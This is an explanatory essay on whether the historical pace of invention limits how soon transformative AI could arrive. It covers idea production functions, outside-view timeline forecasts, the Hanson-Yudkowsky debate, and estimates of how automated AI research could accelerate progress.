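# The pace of invention as a limit on how fast transformative AI could arrive

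## What it means for the pace of invention to limit AI's arrival

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and much of the disagreement is about research. Someone has to invent, build and test a new technology before anyone can use it, and in rich countries the gains from that work have accumulated steadily. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Many forecasters think this steady pace limits how soon AI could transform the world, because people must first invent the technology it requires. Others reply that AI will do much of the inventing, which would make the old pace a poor guide.

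### Transformative AI, invention and diffusion

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives both the rough definition above and a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition, an AI technology qualifies if it meets any of three criteria. It can do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives a transition on that scale. It can perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Or it can drive the transition itself, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might. It need not resemble a human mind and may lack many human abilities. Open Philanthropy also published a short note on the size of the change it had in mind, because others use "transformative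 technologies" or "fourth industrial revolution" to mean something different.

Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University (a different economist from Charles Jones) sets the threshold for transformative AI at a tenfold rise in the rate of progress. The industrial revolution raised the growth rate to something like 10 to 20 times what it had been before 1700, and a transition of similar size should raise it by a similar factor. His *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the threshold to one outcome at a time, such as survival with heart disease or the productivity of a firm, so AI could be transformative in one field while being only useful in another.

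Invention here means the first working version of a new technology, and diffusion means the spread of an existing technology through firms, institutions and daily life. Karnofsky attributes both of the great historical revolutions largely to the "discovery and proliferation" of new technologies and ideas, which covers both processes, but they can run at very different speeds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates them by defining research as automatable once AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Human researchers might still hold their jobs at that point, because of regulation or because laboratories are slow to adopt the new systems.

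The argument about the pace of invention concerns when the first system with transformative abilities could be built. Diffusion is the later process of firms and governments putting that system to use. Slow diffusion would delay the effects of transformative AI without delaying its invention.

### The argument and its premises

Set out step by step, the argument for a limit runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.
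2. The rate of invention equals research effort multiplied by research productivity.
3. Research effort and research productivity have both changed slowly.
4. Therefore transformative AI cannot arrive suddenly.

Research effort here is the effective number of researchers at work, human or AI. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by research effort. Premise 2 is therefore true by definition, since it only rearranges the definition of research productivity. It is still a useful way to account for progress, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) build their study of American industry on it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The 2017 version of the paper measures the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so a less talented researcher on a lower salary adds less to the total.

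The historical evidence bears on premise 3. By that measure, American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, an average of 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity has gradually declined, with no sudden jump in either.

How slow this looks depends on the period and the field. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person at the economic frontier has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, but that growth in total world output has accelerated over the last 10,000. The longer record gives less reason to expect steady growth. A single field can also expand much faster than research as a whole. In 2016, Karnofsky remarked on the rapid influx of people into machine learning and quoted one prominent researcher's estimate that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments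 had since the 1950s. The premise holds for the research effort of a whole economy, but it was already doubtful for AI research in 2016.

Premise 1 also has a weakness. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, an AI system's capabilities depend on the efficiency of its algorithms and on training compute, the amount of computation used to make it. A developer who uses more compute with a known algorithm can get a more capable system without a new idea about AI, although the chips are themselves other people's inventions. If known methods and more compute were enough for transformative AI, its arrival would be limited by money, electricity and chip factories, and the pace of invention would matter less.

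The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the premises do not supply. The first is that a great deal remains to be invented, since otherwise even a slow pace could bring transformative AI soon. Nobody has a good measure of how much remains. Karnofsky thought that no available data or argument justified confidence about timing, but he still put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. The second assumption is that research effort and productivity will keep changing slowly. Premise 3 describes a period in which nearly all researchers were people, who take decades to raise and educate. A forecaster who expects AI systems to join the research workforce in large numbers can therefore accept premise 3 and still reject the conclusion.

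### What exactly is limited

People who discuss a limit of this kind often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that there is a limit on how soon people, with whatever tools they have, can invent transformative AI. This claim bears directly on the date of arrival. If the four steps above support any claim, they support this one.

A separate claim is that there is a limit on how fast AI improves once AI does the research and engineering that produces better AI systems (AI R&D). The opposite view goes back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Here, an intelligence explosion means a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, with years of advances made in months or less. (Cunningham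 and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.) They disagree with Good that an explosion must follow, because even with AI research fully automated, improvements might get harder to find quickly enough to prevent one, or the process might run short of another input such as compute or data. They do not claim to have ruled one out, and two of them wrote in a note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities to assess risk, that they could not exclude an extended and rapid acceleration.

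The widest claim is about everything else that AI might invent, such as drugs, materials and machines, and how far it holds will probably vary by field. Benjamin Jones contrasts pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, with drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up a large share. A superintelligent machine could speed up mathematics enormously but drug development only modestly, because somebody still has to test the compound in cells, then in animals, then in patients. These tests are a bottleneck, meaning a step or input that limits the whole research process however fast the other steps become.

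A person can consistently hold any one of these claims and deny the others. If human researchers took another thirty years to reach transformative AI, and AI then improved itself within months, the pace of invention would have limited AI's arrival but nothing after it. Alternatively, transformative AI could arrive soon and improve quickly while new medicines still take years to get through trials. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this second kind of outcome when they distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems might become very good at the optimisation problems that make up AI research without a matching gain in other economically valuable work.

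The claims cannot be fully separated, for two reasons. First, if transformative AI means a tenfold acceleration of progress, a tight limit on how fast AI can invent other things also limits which systems count as transformative. A system that revolutionised AI research but hardly affected medicine or energy would fall short of Benjamin Jones's bar in both of those fields. Second, AI already contributes to AI research, so "how soon people can invent it" and "how fast AI improves once it helps" describe earlier and later stages of one process that is already under way.

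### The idea production function

Economists have an equation for the relation between research and progress, and most of the formal work on all three claims starts from some version of it. They call it the idea production function. It gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, it usually means productivity, the output people get from given quantities of labour and equipment. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues use A for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. E is research effort.

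The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers working at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. But researchers duplicate one another's work, so λ is probably below 1. At λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.75, or about 1.7.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast progress gets harder as technology advances. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the absolute rate of progress into a growth rate:

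growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

When β is above zero, the same research effort produces slower growth as the level of technology rises. At β = 2.4, for example, researchers who used to produce 1 percent growth a year produce about 0.2 percent once technology has doubled.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort and is written r. It sets the pace of steady progress when people do the research, and in the simple model it also determines whether fully automated research would accelerate (r above 1) or slow down (r below 1).

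The equation comes from the economics of growth. Paul Romer's 1990 paper, part of the work that won him a Nobel Prize in 2018, rested on the observation that any number of people can use an idea at once, so that an invention made once can raise everybody's productivity. In Romer's version β is zero and λ is 1, and a constant number of researchers yields constant growth for ever. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that research effort had risen enormously in the United States while growth rates had stayed level or fallen. With β at zero, growth should have risen along with the number of researchers. Letting β be positive repairs the mismatch, and the equation above is the repaired form. (Jones often writes φ in place of 1−β; the two are the same equation.)

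### A worked example

If λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year, A can grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction E^λ / A^β grow at the same rate. The top grows at 0.75 × 4 = 3 percent a year, and the bottom grows at 2.4 times the growth rate of A. The steady growth rate of A is therefore 3 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. A shortcut is to multiply the growth rate of effort by r, which is 0.75 / 2.4 = 0.3125.

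Growth in the model also tends towards this rate. If technology advances faster than this for a while, A^β outgrows E^λ and the growth rate falls back, and if it advances more slowly, the growth rate rises.

Research productivity falls by 4 percent a year throughout, because a growing number of researchers produce the same 1.25 percent. Progress can even speed up while research productivity falls, provided that effort grows fast enough. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), AI progress may accelerate in calendar time even as each improvement needs more work than the last, if more contributors work in parallel and share results so that they don't repeat each other's work.

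If research effort stops growing but every researcher stays at work, technology keeps improving, but ever more slowly. Its growth rate starts at 1.25 percent a year, falls to half that after about 33 years and to a quarter after 100, and continues towards zero. After a century, technology is about 1.8 times its starting level, compared with about 3.5 times if effort had kept growing.

If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then resumes growing by 4 percent a year, progress rises at first to about 2.1 percent a year and then drifts back to 1.25 percent. The level of technology ends up about 24 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Reaching Benjamin Jones's tenfold bar by numbers alone would take about 22 times as many researchers on the first day, and staying there would require research effort to grow by 40 percent a year. American research effort has grown by an average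 of 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, and a human workforce has no realistic prospect of growing at the required rate. Charles Jones concludes that, because the number of human researchers cannot outgrow the population forever, long-run growth in income per person is proportional to population growth.

These parameter values are illustrative. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 0.75 only to check their results. In their main calculation, they set λ to 1 and estimate β at 3.4 for the American economy. Those values give an r of about 0.29, close to the example's 0.31, so steady growth is nearly the same. Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from a long period of steady growth, but learn little about either value alone. A sudden change in effort would allow them to estimate the two separately, because λ governs the first response and β governs how quickly it wears off. Effort across the economy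 has mostly changed slowly, so the historical record offers few such cases.

The equation serves for all three of the claims about limits, but its symbols stand for different things in each.

| The limit is on | A measures | E comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How soon people can invent transformative AI | AI technology, up to the transformative level | Human researchers and their tools, including present AI |
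| How fast AI improves once it does AI research | AI technology from then on | AI systems, whose research ability rises with A |
| How fast AI can invent other technologies | Medicine, materials, energy and so on, each separately | AI systems, together with people, laboratories and equipment |

An estimate of β for one row may be badly wrong for another. Bloom and colleagues put it at 0.2 for the density of transistors on computer chips, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy. The middle row also differs from the others in what drives E. When people do the research, E grows because of outside factors such as population, education and budgets. When AI does it, a rise in A also raises E, so the calculation above, which took the growth of effort as given, no longer applies.

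There are two reasons for caution about the equation itself. First, E is a single quantity, so a thousand researchers who can do only routine work may count the same as ten who can do something new. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard models of AI progress on this ground, because they measure research in units of efficiency and so don't distinguish doing known tasks more efficiently from becoming able to do new ones. This simplification is fairly harmless for human researchers, whose abilities change little from one generation to the next, but it could matter a great deal for AI systems. Second, the equation treats λ as a constant, so every doubling of research effort helps by the same proportion, however many doublings came before it.

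### Three positions

The first position is that the past pace of invention is a real limit, because whatever makes ideas harder for people to find may also make them harder for machines to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises this possibility as an objection to forecasts of explosive growth.

Others think the limit comes from a shortage of researchers, which AI could end. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that automated research can offset diminishing returns when better technology and higher output both feed back into further research.

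A third group expects invention to speed up until steps that researchers must do in sequence set a new limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* argues that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work and recombine it. The limit could also come from a minimum time between one AI system and the improved successor it helps to build, a mechanism that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats as particularly likely.

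## The case that the past pace of invention is a limit

People who hold this view reason mostly from how long ambitious technologies have taken to build and how often progress has jumped ahead of its trend. They expect AI to follow the usual pattern unless there is a strong reason to think otherwise. Forecasters call this taking an outside view. The simplest version considers only how long people have been trying to build AI.

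### A forecast from failures alone

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the start of the field of AI. Once a year this person hears how much effort went into AI research and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, which would easily count as transformative AI. By the end of 2020, no one had built it. Davidson asks how likely the person should think it is that someone will build AGI by the end of 2036.

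Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Laplace worked out a rule for such cases: after n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the following year and about 20 percent for the 16 years to 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, and ambitious research projects rarely go like that. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose p, the chance of success in the first trial, and the rule becomes:

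chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/p)

Laplace's rule is the special case where p is 1/2. (The full version has another setting, for how quickly failures pull the estimate down, but reasonable values of it make little difference.)

Davidson's central value for p is 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He bases it on comparisons between AGI and other classes of invention, such as technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to develop. In that class he lists 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years to complete. He calls all of these comparisons fairly weak.

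With p = 1/300 and 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(64 + 300) = 1/364, or a little under 0.3 percent. The chance of failure in every one of the next 16 years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves 363/379, or about 0.96. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4 percent.

The 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because somebody who starts from 1/300 already gives AGI an even chance of taking until about 2255 and so expects a few decades of failure. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5 percent must have believed before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The record of failure can't justify so low a number. The forecast depends mostly on the judgement about p, which rests on a loose comparison with other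 inventions.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the framework with diagrams. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong rejected the whole framework, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He compared his results with those of a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The results differed a lot for the early years but were within a factor of two of each other after a few decades. This is because the number of remaining steps is unknown in the sequential model, so after enough time there is some chance that only one is left.

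### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson also counts trials by effort. In one version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. A year contains about 4 trials if the total grows by 4 percent, and about 11 if it grows by 12 percent. In another version, the trials are percentage increases in the computing power that developers use for the largest AI systems. Davidson expected both quantities to keep growing fast, which would put unusually many trials in the years before 2036.

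His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 rise accordingly:

| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column is for people who think the serious attempt began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable. Davidson got his overall figure of 8 percent by averaging these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, after adjusting the weights for how well each version predicted the failures so far. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 percent.

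Even on a pure outside view, a forecaster who accounts for rising research effort gets a higher probability of transformative AI than one who counts years. The difference could become very large if AI systems count as researchers. If each 1 percent increase in total research effort is one trial, doubling the total amounts to about 70 trials, and a large enough AI workforce might do that quickly.

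By the end of 2025 the calendar-year version included five more years of failure, assuming nobody had built AGI in Davidson's sense. This lowers the yearly chance to 1/369 and the chance of success in the 11 years to the end of 2036 to about 3 percent. The forecast fell even though AI systems improved enormously over those five years, because it takes into account only whether AGI has been built. Davidson listed this as a weakness in 2021. He thought then that it made the near-term numbers too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but it may now make them too low.

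Forecasters have moved the other way. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a period of scepticism in 2025 about early dates gave way in early 2026 to many experts predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Their change of mind is not strong evidence in itself, but it came from the kind of information that Davidson's framework deliberately leaves out. He meant his 2021 figure of 8 percent as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and it now needs a good deal of updating.

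### Many small innovations

A base rate for the date does not settle how the last stretch of progress would go. It might creep forward on many fronts, or one team might find a missing insight and leave everybody else behind. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, in a series of blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.)

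Hanson starts from the fact that people use tools to improve other tools, often in loops. Sometimes a set of tools is especially good for improving one another, and the result is a burst of progress that usually runs out quickly. He counts no more than three bursts in all of human history that were big and sustained enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially. He then imagines a company called UberTool, which plans to keep its inventions to itself and go on improving its own tools until it can take over most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

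The nearest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools. He understood earlier than almost anybody what such tools would look like, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a few brilliant insights were enough for runaway improvement, his team had an excellent chance of achieving it. But its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson thinks this is because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", more than any single team can supply, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

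Hanson later applied the same reasoning to dates, estimating in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI is at least a century away, and perhaps several. His evidence included research on the size of innovations, which he reads as finding that most innovation is "lots of little things", and citation counts, which he thinks show that no academic field progresses mainly in big lumps.

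Yudkowsky answered that the human brain has stayed nearly constant since the beginning of agriculture, even as people made discoveries, such as writing, science and computers, that made further discoveries easier. An AI that could rewrite its own design would remove that constant. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is a mistake to extrapolate from a graph of progress against time. He would instead plot the quality of designs against the amount of thinking that goes into them. Even if that relation stayed the same, progress over time would look completely different once better designs also meant better thinking.

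He responded to the worry that each improvement might need exponentially more work than the last by comparing AI progress to evolution. Natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors as it produced human intelligence, he argued, and it doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further step. The analogy is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about how hard engineers or AI systems would find the next improvement to an AI.

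Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, while he was using what social scientists had long understood about innovation. He also checked the theory against history. If changes to the thinking process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but as far as he could tell, the three transitions raised growth by similar factors. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. He suspected that industry depended less on a scientific way of thinking, which had appeared in many times and places, than on networks of specialists that only a large economy could support.

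### How often technologies have jumped

Hanson's argument is stronger against one team racing ahead of the world than against fast progress overall. He accepts that growth has jumped before, and by Yudkowsky's account, he extrapolated that after the next jump the economy would double in about a month. Small insights also accumulate faster when more workers look for them, and some of those workers could be AI systems.

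History provides some evidence of how often progress jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined 38 technological trends for *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of ordinary progress. Subtracting the five years that passed makes the jump 95 years.

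The group found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace. Nuclear weapons were among the largest, worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that about a third of the trends had at least one such jump, and that the average rate was about 0.1 percent per trend per year. At that rate, a given trend has roughly a 2 percent chance of a century-sized jump over 20 years. Even this is probably too high for a typical technology, because the group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Neither of its two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other was image recognition around AlexNet, a neural network that won a contest in 2012. The image recognition trend had only two years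 of earlier data.

These findings support the expectation that AI will not leap a century ahead overnight, but they give less support to the idea that its pace will stay the same. Grace noticed that the pace of progress changed abruptly in 15 of the trends, nearly always alongside a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. After the printing press, for example, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43.

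Steady progress can also produce a sudden result when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one flew the whole way at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Gradual gains in AI research skills might similarly make little difference until a system can finish a whole project unaided.

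### AI as normal technology

The best-known recent statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to be transformative in the same way. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity.

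*AI as Normal Technology* separates several stages that people often treat as one. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title illustrate them. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Developers turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Individuals then start to use the product, and finally organisations and habits adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention need not speed up the later stages.

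Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the invention of new methods is limited by researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and publishing more papers does not guarantee that anyone explores unfashionable alternatives. They also describe AI's history as a ladder of generality, on which each new method lets people handle more tasks with less effort per task. Nobody knows how many rungs remain. The organisers of the Dartmouth conference, for example, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months.

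Applications are slow to develop because developers have to learn from the world outside the laboratory. A self-driving car that works most of the time is not good enough, and its rare failures appear only over many miles of driving. Much of what skilled workers know is unwritten, so developers can't simply collect it as training data. People also have to experiment more slowly to stay safe when the stakes are higher. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

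Adoption depends on how fast people and institutions change. Factories had electric power for decades before it raised their productivity much, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their layouts around it. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for AI to be an exception, since even with a more capable model, a hospital still has to rewrite its procedures and liability for the model's mistakes still has to be settled.

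Most of this evidence concerns applications and adoption. It is good evidence that the effects of AI will take time, which Narayanan puts at "decades, not months or years" in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. It is much weaker evidence about when somebody could build the first transformative system. The case for a limit there depends on the argument about crowded research fields and an unknown number of rungs, which is more a reason for uncertainty than a reason to expect a late date. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show AI is continuous with past technologies.

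The two authors have since reaffirmed their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn readers against adopting the thesis out of disappointment with a particular model, since it never depended on AI capabilities stalling. They plan to publish a book on it in 2027. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems improving themselves. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work.

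### Diminishing returns and hard problems

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that an intelligence explosion will produce systems far more intelligent than any human. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it.

Thorstad's central objection is that the hypothesis requires a long run of improvements that do not shrink. Suppose one AI system designs a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one 5 percent better still, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if the improvements never stop, the systems level off at about 21 percent better than the first. He gives several reasons to expect returns to shrink. Good ideas become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed across American industry, and speeding up one part of research leaves the slower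 parts as bottlenecks. Computers also face physical limits on energy and on the size of their components.

Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce only linear gains in performance, in fields such as chess and weather prediction. Whether gains look linear depends heavily on the scale. On the Elo scale for chess, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so it is hard to say whether its growth has been linear. Thorstad's argument is about how far and how fast AI would improve after the first transformative system, and it leaves the date of that system open.

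Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang focus more on the whole economy in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023). They accept that AI is progressing rapidly in some areas but argue that its hardest problems will determine its effect on growth. Handling physical objects has proved much harder for machines than many tasks that people find intellectually demanding. Workers also rely on knowledge they can't put into words, and regulation and social resistance would slow adoption even if engineers solved the technical problems. Any list of unsolved problems from 2023 will be out of date by now. The argument can still hold, because it needs only some essential tasks to stay hard, but its supporters then have to say which tasks those are and why AI will not learn them.

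### Whether the old rates still apply

A past rate is a good guide only while the process behind it stays the same. Yudkowsky accepted such projections when the process changed only slightly. If people began taking drugs that each added five IQ points, he found it plausible that the economy would double in about seven years, because the basic relations would still hold. He would not extend such projections to an AI that redesigned itself.

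The best reply is that research has already changed a great deal without any such break. Scientists acquired powerful instruments, then computers, then the internet, and each changed how they worked, yet income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Ramani and Wang list world-changing technologies, including electricity and computers, and note that none pushed trend growth in American income per person above 3 percent. Engelbart's team is a small-scale example of the same pattern. Anyone who says that a new tool will transform the pace of invention has to explain why so many earlier tools did not.

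But steady growth does not show that those tools had little effect, because ideas may have been getting harder to find, and growth might have fallen without computers. AI may also differ from the earlier tools. A microscope or a search engine makes a researcher more productive, but a person still has to choose the question, plan the work and judge the result. An AI system that did all of this would, unlike those tools, add to the number of researchers.

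The precedents are therefore good evidence about AI that assists researchers but much weaker evidence about AI that replaces them. Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that caution no longer clearly favours the slow view either. Sceptics used to say that forecasts of human-level AI rested on hunches and fragile chains of reasoning, and that people should wait for solid evidence such as clear empirical trends. Schubert shares some of that instinct but doubts that it still supports the view that human-level AI is far off.

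## The case that AI researchers remove the limit

If AI systems become able to do a researcher's whole job, the supply of researchers will no longer depend on how many people a country can raise and educate. A company that has trained such a model can run as many copies as its computers allow, and each copy works faster as the computers improve. People who make this argument accept that invention has been slow so far, but they think this was because researchers were scarce, and they expect the pace to change when the scarcity ends.

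American research effort has grown by an average of 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, a rate at which 100-fold growth takes about 109 years. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect a fully automated AI research workforce to grow 100-fold in months or years. They say the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much, which is faster than the 4.3 percent average implies. Their evidence is the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability, which has fallen roughly 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. At those rates, 100-fold growth would take between about eight months and a little over two years. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, so software improvements alone would take somewhat longer.

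Earlier tools helped people build better tools without setting off runaway progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, and some of them were presumably designing the next photocopier. But copying papers is a tiny part of designing a photocopier, so the feedback loop died out almost at once. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over a growing share, and eventually all, of the work of building its successor.

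### From Good's argument to a toy model

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) is the source of the argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after building one.

The argument leaves out the quantities that determine how fast this would happen. A machine that spent a century designing a slightly better machine would satisfy every step, but the result would not be an explosion. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth conference, proposed a toy model with numbers, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. The halving makes sense if the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, because on machines twice as fast they do the same work in half the time. If the first doubling takes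 two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. An infinite number of these doublings would take four years in total, so the model reaches infinite speed after four years.

No real computer can do that. The model's weak point is its assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of work, which is equivalent to setting β to zero and λ to 1 in the idea production function. Charles Jones rejected a β of zero for the American economy. A λ of 1 is easier to defend here, because making a researcher think twice as fast doesn't add a second person who might duplicate someone's work. An AI company could therefore avoid some duplication by using extra computing power to speed up its AI researchers instead of copying them, as long as their experiments also ran faster.

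### How many AI researchers one company could run

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. To estimate the size of an automated workforce, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one day of a researcher's work.

For the first number they take OpenAI, which they think has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. For the second they use results from a set of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 (half a million) tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The calculation is then:

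10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is 20 million researchers working at once. The estimate of tokens per researcher-day could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million researchers. The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The estimate assumes that a system as good as a top human researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which could easily be wrong. The token count comes from models that attempted research tasks, and matching an expert over a full day may take far more tokens. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites evidence that the best AI systems of the time could outperform experts on some tasks when both had two hours, but that people did better with more time. An expert-level system might also be a much larger model that costs more per token.

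Still, the main conclusion would hold even if a day of expert-level work took 100 times as much computing power as Chan and colleagues assume. The same computers would then support 200,000 AI researchers, far more than any AI company employs. If the work took 10,000 times as much, they would support only 2,000, and the company would gain little. The calculation also assumes that the company uses all of its computing power for research. If it kept nine-tenths for paying customers, it would have 2 million AI researchers in the central case.

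A huge workforce speeds up research only if the extra workers are useful. Chan and colleagues think AI progress would slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This is a good reason to think that researchers matter, but a weaker reason to think that ten times as many would help by a similar amount. A company with few researchers would assign them to its best projects first, so each additional researcher would get a less promising one.

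Researchers' ability may also matter more than their number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticizes the standard models for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example from chess. In 1999, Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. If AI systems fall a little short of the best human researchers, millions of copies might contribute much less than you would expect from their number. But if they become better than the best humans, a small gain in ability could be worth more than a large gain in numbers.

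### The condition for acceleration

Adding millions of AI researchers would raise the pace of AI research once. For the pace to keep rising, their discoveries have to enlarge or improve the workforce quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of making new discoveries. Forethought separates the initial jump from the later acceleration, and asks whether progress could accelerate even if the stock of computer chips never grew. The feedback loop could be faster in software than in hardware, because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while new chips can take years to manufacture.

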